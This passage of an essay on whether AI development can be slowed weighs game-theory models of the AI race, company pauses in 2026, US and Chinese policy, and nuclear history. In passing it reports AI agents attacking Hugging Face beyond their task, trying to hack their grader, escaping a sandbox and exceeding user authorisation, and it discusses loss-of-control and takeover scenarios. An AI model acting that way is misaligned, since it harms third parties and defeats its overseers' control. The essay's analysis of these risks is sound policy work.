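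A real halt, in which neither side builds anything, needs a different model. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, provides one. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash's claim that states can't deter each other from building AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

In the post's model, nothing changes if both sides stop. A side that builds unopposed either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for everyone. Building is worthwhile only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, is greater than the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad it would be. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 50% chance of catastrophe, which is Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. The post notes that Amodei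 and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

The harm of losing the race to a rival doesn't affect this crossover. That harm matters only if the rival builds, and then building too is always better unless catastrophe is certain. The fear of coming second can therefore push two countries in a trust dilemma to race, but it can't turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

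One commenter on the post objected that the people in charge have personal stakes. An ageing leader who got superintelligence soon could live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government leaders aren't thinking about this yet but that the heads of AI companies might be. If so, a company could race even when that was against its country's interests.

### A worked example with unequal rivals

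Roussel and colleagues use a model that also covers rivals of unequal strength. Their preprint has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which is zero for equal rivals.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the leader's advantage settles the result.
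- s is a state's level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured in safe wins. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

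P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a state that pauses works like adding 1 − s, or 0.15, to the racer's capability. A state's expected utility is

EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where r is the rival's level of safety.

Two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all contest, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, with no risk of catastrophe. If one races instead, its chance of finishing first rises to about 82%. Allowing for the 15% risk, this means a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, which is worth the added risk of catastrophe only if C is below about 1.59.

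Suppose the rival is already racing. A state that races too has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win is only 18%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 12.3%, because the reckless rival will probably finish first. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of a safe win by 24 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by less than 3, which makes sense only if C is above about 8.86.

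For these two rivals, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59 and a trust dilemma when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The same comparison gives general formulas for the two thresholds. Let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

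C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

It should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

These formulas give the following values of C:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | above 1.59 | above 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | above 0.81 | above 5.91 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | above 0.76 | above 2.16 |
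| Leader by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | always | above 1.35 |
| Laggard by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | above 3.56 | above 16.38 |

Pausing is easier to justify when the prize is smaller or the winner is less certain. Agreement is harder between unequal rivals. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause, so it has little to gain from racing. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. Both states race if C is below about 1.35, and both pause if it is above about 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". As with chicken, this still produces superintelligence, because one racer is enough.

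### What a pause means in the model

A state that pauses in this model can still win. When two equal rivals both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula it only changes how the chance of winning is divided between the two states. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow and careful development than to a ban, and a state that would accept slower development might still refuse a ban.

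The 15% risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, including one with more than 2,700 respondents, 38% to 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. Their model also uses one number, s, to set both the danger of racing and the speed it adds, so in the model a state that thinks racing is nearly safe must also think it hardly helps. Real governments may think racing is both safe and fast. If a state puts the risk at 1% but still expects the speed that the model attaches to a 15% risk, its first threshold rises from 1.59 to about 38.

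In the model, two states play the game once. In line with Armstrong and his co-authors, Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They also expect that in a longer contest, a state might pause only until getting ahead was worth more to it than further safety work. Even so, their model disproves the claim that stopping is always against a state's interest, because a single counterexample with reasonable numbers is enough. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether stopping is in a real government's interest.

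### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid some of this dependence on numbers by starting from the racers' own beliefs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, hence the paper's title. They think such a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational, know this and care most about their own survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

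One danger of a race is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

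Another danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could see gradual progress coming and keep up or interfere. But a sudden leap would leave researchers very little time to learn to control the system, and if they failed, an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers' army.

Even a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous to the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments. They could use that advantage to end democracy at home, even if the country had joined the race to protect it.

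Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and mutual racing a payoff of 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

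The result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state concerned with survival would count being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, no better than extinction. If holding back alone is worth −10, the required confidence rises from 11% to about 58%. That is still short of certainty, but much harder to reach between rivals who spy on each other.

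One of their own examples also supports racing. In it, the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If domination by China is as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. Not building would be safer only if an agreement brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

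The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who cite them, reply that a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. This is less convincing for companies that sell each new model while developing the next, because the work towards superintelligence is largely the same as the work on next year's product. The largest data centres are still big enough for governments to see from outside, which would help with verification.

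### How much the winner would win

Katzke and Futerman grant that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it. They use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough for complete world domination, and point out that having one depends on how advanced everyone else's AI systems are. An AI system at level 30 might let its owner dominate countries with systems at level 15 but not countries with systems at level 29.

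Large leads may be hard to get. If extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the leader must spend more on each advance than its followers spend on catching up. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model. On a security scale from one to five, AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three, and stopping a determined state requires five. Rivals who feared domination could also sabotage the leader. And an army still needs large numbers of weapons, which factories can't produce as fast as software improves.

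The most serious objection to this is that recursive self-improvement might be so fast that a lead of a few months would be overwhelming. Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic makes this objection harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid growth would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. They also argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Some racers reply that safety researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. That may be true of technical research, but more capable systems won't speed up the negotiation of a treaty.

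Because of their doubts about the prize, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They then say that racing is no longer dominant. It is still weakly dominant, because a state that races never does worse than if it had held back, and does better if its rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because, they argue, cooperation would make AI safer and war less likely. A racer who expects little from cooperation has no reason to accept that change.

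### A rival who is not afraid

All these arguments for restraint depend on what the rival believes. Suppose that American officials put the chance of losing control at 20%, Chinese officials put it at 2%, and both think catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the crossover is then at 10%. The Americans would rather that nobody built superintelligence. But the Chinese would build it even if the Americans stopped, so the Americans do better by building it too, even if their own estimate of the danger is correct. The result is the same with the countries reversed.

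Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the risks the same way, though they list differing perceptions as a matter for further work. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the harm they perceive in losing control, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. Their evidence includes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns researchers and the American public rather than the few officials who would decide. Trump's remark in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he still gave more weight to winning than to the harm of losing control.

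Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too, because it appears to confirm that restraint is hopeless. Beliefs about risk can also change, especially after an accident. A supporter of racing can reasonably answer that a government shouldn't stake its survival on a rival changing its mind in time.

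A rival who isn't afraid may still respond to incentives. Penalties for racing would reduce its gain from breaking an agreement, and so would a smaller difference between coming first and second. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, halving that difference also halves the risk at which restraint becomes rational. The leading states could try to reduce the difference by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. But if the winner gained a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep the promise, and its rivals would know that before they agreed to stop.

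## How rival companies and rival states have behaved

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up time or sales for weeks at a time, while other companies went on releasing models and the American government declined to slow anyone down. No company would do this if racing were every developer's best choice whatever the others did.

### Evidence that competitors won't hold back

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presents itself as an example of responsible development for the industry, so the change is good evidence for the race argument. It is also what a company would do in a trust dilemma if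 it expected its rivals to race.

In June Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would join one only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop "under the same conditions". Anthropic also said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an agreement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. *What’s Happening Now* reports that none of the other large developers responded immediately.

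When OpenAI held back, its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down and within days of OpenAI's longest pause. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Models take months to train and test, so most of the work on these probably came before the pauses. The releases show that Google and Anthropic didn't copy OpenAI's restraint, but they don't show that either company sped up to exploit it.

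### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack into the program that graded them. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

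Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In September another agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the company's claim that it paused "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but a second decision makes it more believable. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In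 internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

A company that gives up a finished product weeks before its release is not racing regardless of risk. But each of these decisions followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's own systems, some of it very public, so they don't show that the company would stop as a precaution. Continuing might also have harmed OpenAI more than stopping, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

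### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn is a better test, because the company says no accident prompted it. Amodei made the case beforehand, on 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier". By pacing he means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, and he explicitly excludes halting the training of new models. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how a badly aligned swarm could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

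When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. He writes that the models of the time were so simple that using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

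His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access to its work much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

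Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed its work, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

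Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, so that people have time to study it first. Anthropic can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he recommends, as one would expect from a company competing with rivals that don't wait at all.

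The delay also took up staff time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They and their AI tools found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Earlier that year, Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for longer, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

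Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the training start. Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in October, among the business risks in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches concedes that this disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a company can be taken to court for a false statement in a prospectus.

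Anthropic's six-week delay affected one stage of its work. The company carried on with smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calculates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

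He rates the waiting periods more highly. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model that has very wide uncertainty and assumes such automation is coming fairly soon. But the ranking is plausible even if the numbers are wrong, because a company that postpones one training run can still improve its methods while it waits, whereas a company that can't use its best model for research loses some of the help that speeds up its work.

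### Calls for a common limit

OpenAI's leaders have asked for a ceiling on AI capability, which no company could sensibly adopt alone. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree on common limits, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a stated milestone. He thinks time is short because AI could help find fundamentally better training methods as soon as 2027.

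Perplexity, his proposed yardstick, measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute. But companies also use reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can improve a model's work without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still build something much more powerful. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help if rivals could agree on them.

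Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and would relax them as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it. This departs from Altman's remark in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

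OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. More than three years later, the company was still asking its rivals to agree on a first limit.

### Whether the calls serve the companies that make them

Many critics suspect that leading companies ask for regulation to protect their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers, as Freedom Bunker relates. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about the company's proposal in June, calls a pause convenient for Anthropic because it would keep earning billions while its competitors stood still. Amodei published his request for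 legislation eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, both companies also support three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Tighter controls would hold back their Chinese competitors.

Amodei mentions the accusation in his September essay. The best reply to it is in the details of his proposal. The waiting period would apply to frontier models, so it would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals but wouldn't affect a company like Argil unless it tried to train a frontier model itself. In that case, the cost of chips would be a much bigger obstacle than legal fees. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees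 with him on both points. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for one weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

The critics are right that a speed limit for everybody tends to keep the leader in front. But if restraint benefits the leading companies, it is not true that racing is their best choice whatever others do, and a common limit should be easier to agree on. The charge of self-interest may be a reason to distrust the companies' motives, but it does not support the argument that nobody can slow down.

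In 2026, two of the leading developers slowed down while others carried on, and neither dropped out of the race as a result. This refutes the race argument in its simplest form. It doesn't show that any developer could stop, because all the pauses were short or partial, and OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to keep building more capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that this conflates two claims, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

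The companies also don't think that voluntary steps are enough. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. Both are asking governments to require competitors to take steps that they themselves are reluctant to take alone.

### The American government

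Donald Trump has so far refused, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agree to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord leaves room for regulation later, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor may well embarrass a careless company, but nobody can use the accord to make the company stop.

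Trump's government has not behaved like one that expects the winner to take everything, either. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are well suited to AI, to approved customers in China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. Still, a government that believed second place meant permanent defeat would hardly have approved the sales. The administration may have wanted the revenue, or thought that China would be easier to influence if it depended on American chips. Either motive suggests that it was weighing the race against other interests.

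Congress may change American policy after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In November they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

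The proposals vary widely in strength. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Other lawmakers want some companies to keep a kill switch for their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and wants the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus.

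A ban is unlikely to pass soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Lawmakers have not agreed on a core set of ideas or on whether a federal law should override state laws. Audits or a waiting period seem more achievable, because some Republicans also want to slow AI down and several heads of AI companies say they want rules. Such a law would remove most of the risk an American company takes by waiting, because its American competitors, though not its Chinese ones, would have to wait too.

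### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and Xinhua called the discussions candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On 25 September, after Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

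Before the next meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts, along with Bessent's statement that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

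Neither leader is reported to have offered to build less capable systems or to build them more slowly. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and officials who have met to compare testing methods may find it easier to negotiate limits later. The talks are some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI in limited ways, but not yet evidence that either would give up a possible advantage.

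### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American officials usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI at the University of Cambridge, finds little evidence for this in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the Chinese government's policy has concentrated more on using AI across the economy. He considers the belief in a race dangerous because it can cause one. If the United States rushes to build a decisive technology to beat China, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing.

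The best-known evidence on the other side is Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence. Chinese companies have also worked hard to learn from American models. Anthropic says Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. It also says another company, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges it had disclosed in February. These figures appear in a December 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

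Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, or wants investors to think it does. They don't show that the state has made it a national goal, though the Chinese government could quickly adopt a company's goal. The campaigns to copy competitors' coding models are ambiguous too, because a company might do this to build superintelligence or only to sell a good coding assistant. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case relies on published policy, which would not mention a secret project. The public evidence shows that Chinese companies are racing to keep up with American ones, but not that their government is racing to reach superintelligence first.

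This matters for the United States because a follower that depends on the leader may slow down when the leader does.

### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

The ChinaTalk article tries to measure that dependence. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the real American lead is about two months longer by the article's estimate. Amodei's own range is six to twelve months.

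The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, bases the second figure on computing power. It calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute then estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens Chinese companies' lag by about six and a half months. That leaves a gap of about six and a half months, close to the one that Epoch observes.

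Followers have other advantages besides distillation. Chinese companies can buy last year's training data at a fraction of the price, use methods that Americans have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind.

If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The gap between them might hardly change, or might even widen. But the American companies would still be developing more capable systems in private, so the public and China would see new models later while the technology itself advanced as fast as before.

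A limit on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would slow the technology itself. According to the article, such a limit would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took. The institute's figures allow a rough estimate. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead.

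The evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates of its value differ a good deal. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block bulk copying, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If these measures keep working, Chinese companies would lose less from an American slowdown, because they already get less help from American models. But Anthropic expects copiers to find ways round the measures, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Chinese companies appear to be closest to the frontier in coding, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement and hacking. Smuggled chips or rented foreign data centres could narrow the gap in computing power, and nobody knows exactly what form an American slowdown would take.

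The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Lifland thinks an agreement is probably essential. The disagreement is mostly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. If a few extra months of testing would make each new model safe, the American lead is long enough. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, and a lead of six to twelve months is too short for that. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

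## What the history of nuclear weapons shows about spread and restraint

People who cite the atomic bomb as proof that nobody can stop a technology may mean that somebody was bound to build the first one, that it was bound to spread, or that its owners were bound to keep building more. The evidence is different for each claim.

### The first bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if one neutron could make an atomic nucleus give off two neutrons, the reaction might multiply and release enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Two years later he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Britain's leading physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They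 also thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind.

The idea of a chain reaction became much more obvious after December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw, all within about a week, that fission might sustain a chain reaction.

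Szilard tried again to keep research on chain reactions secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", but in March 1939 he agreed to delay publishing his results because his colleagues wanted him to. Another American laboratory promised to hold back its future papers, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree to it, because they believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared losing money for research on nuclear power if others published first. On 22 April they published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later there was a secret meeting on fission in Germany, and the German war office started a project.

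One laboratory was enough to defeat the plan, as the race argument would predict. But Weart thinks the French might have found the proposal more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them about it. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie that February, but he didn't mention secrecy. A little over a year later, physicists did censor themselves fairly completely. The findings they withheld included a way to make plutonium in a reactor, which led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. They also withheld the discovery that engineers could separate enough uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions easily, to make a bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

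Knowing that a bomb was possible was not enough to produce one. Ord counts programmes in all five of the war's major powers: the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the American one succeeded during the war, and it nearly stalled. British scientists sent a report of their most advanced findings to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit led to a serious American effort. The United States then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. At its peak the project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

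The idea of an atomic bomb was hard to avoid once physicists knew about fission, but building one by 1945 depended on a commitment that only one of five governments at war made. Without that commitment, somebody would probably have built a bomb later, but nobody can say how much later, because every other country that succeeded did so after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked.

### A rival who was not racing

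The Americans began work on nuclear weapons because they feared a German bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had started early. But *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, reports that the Nazis decided in 1942 against anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme.

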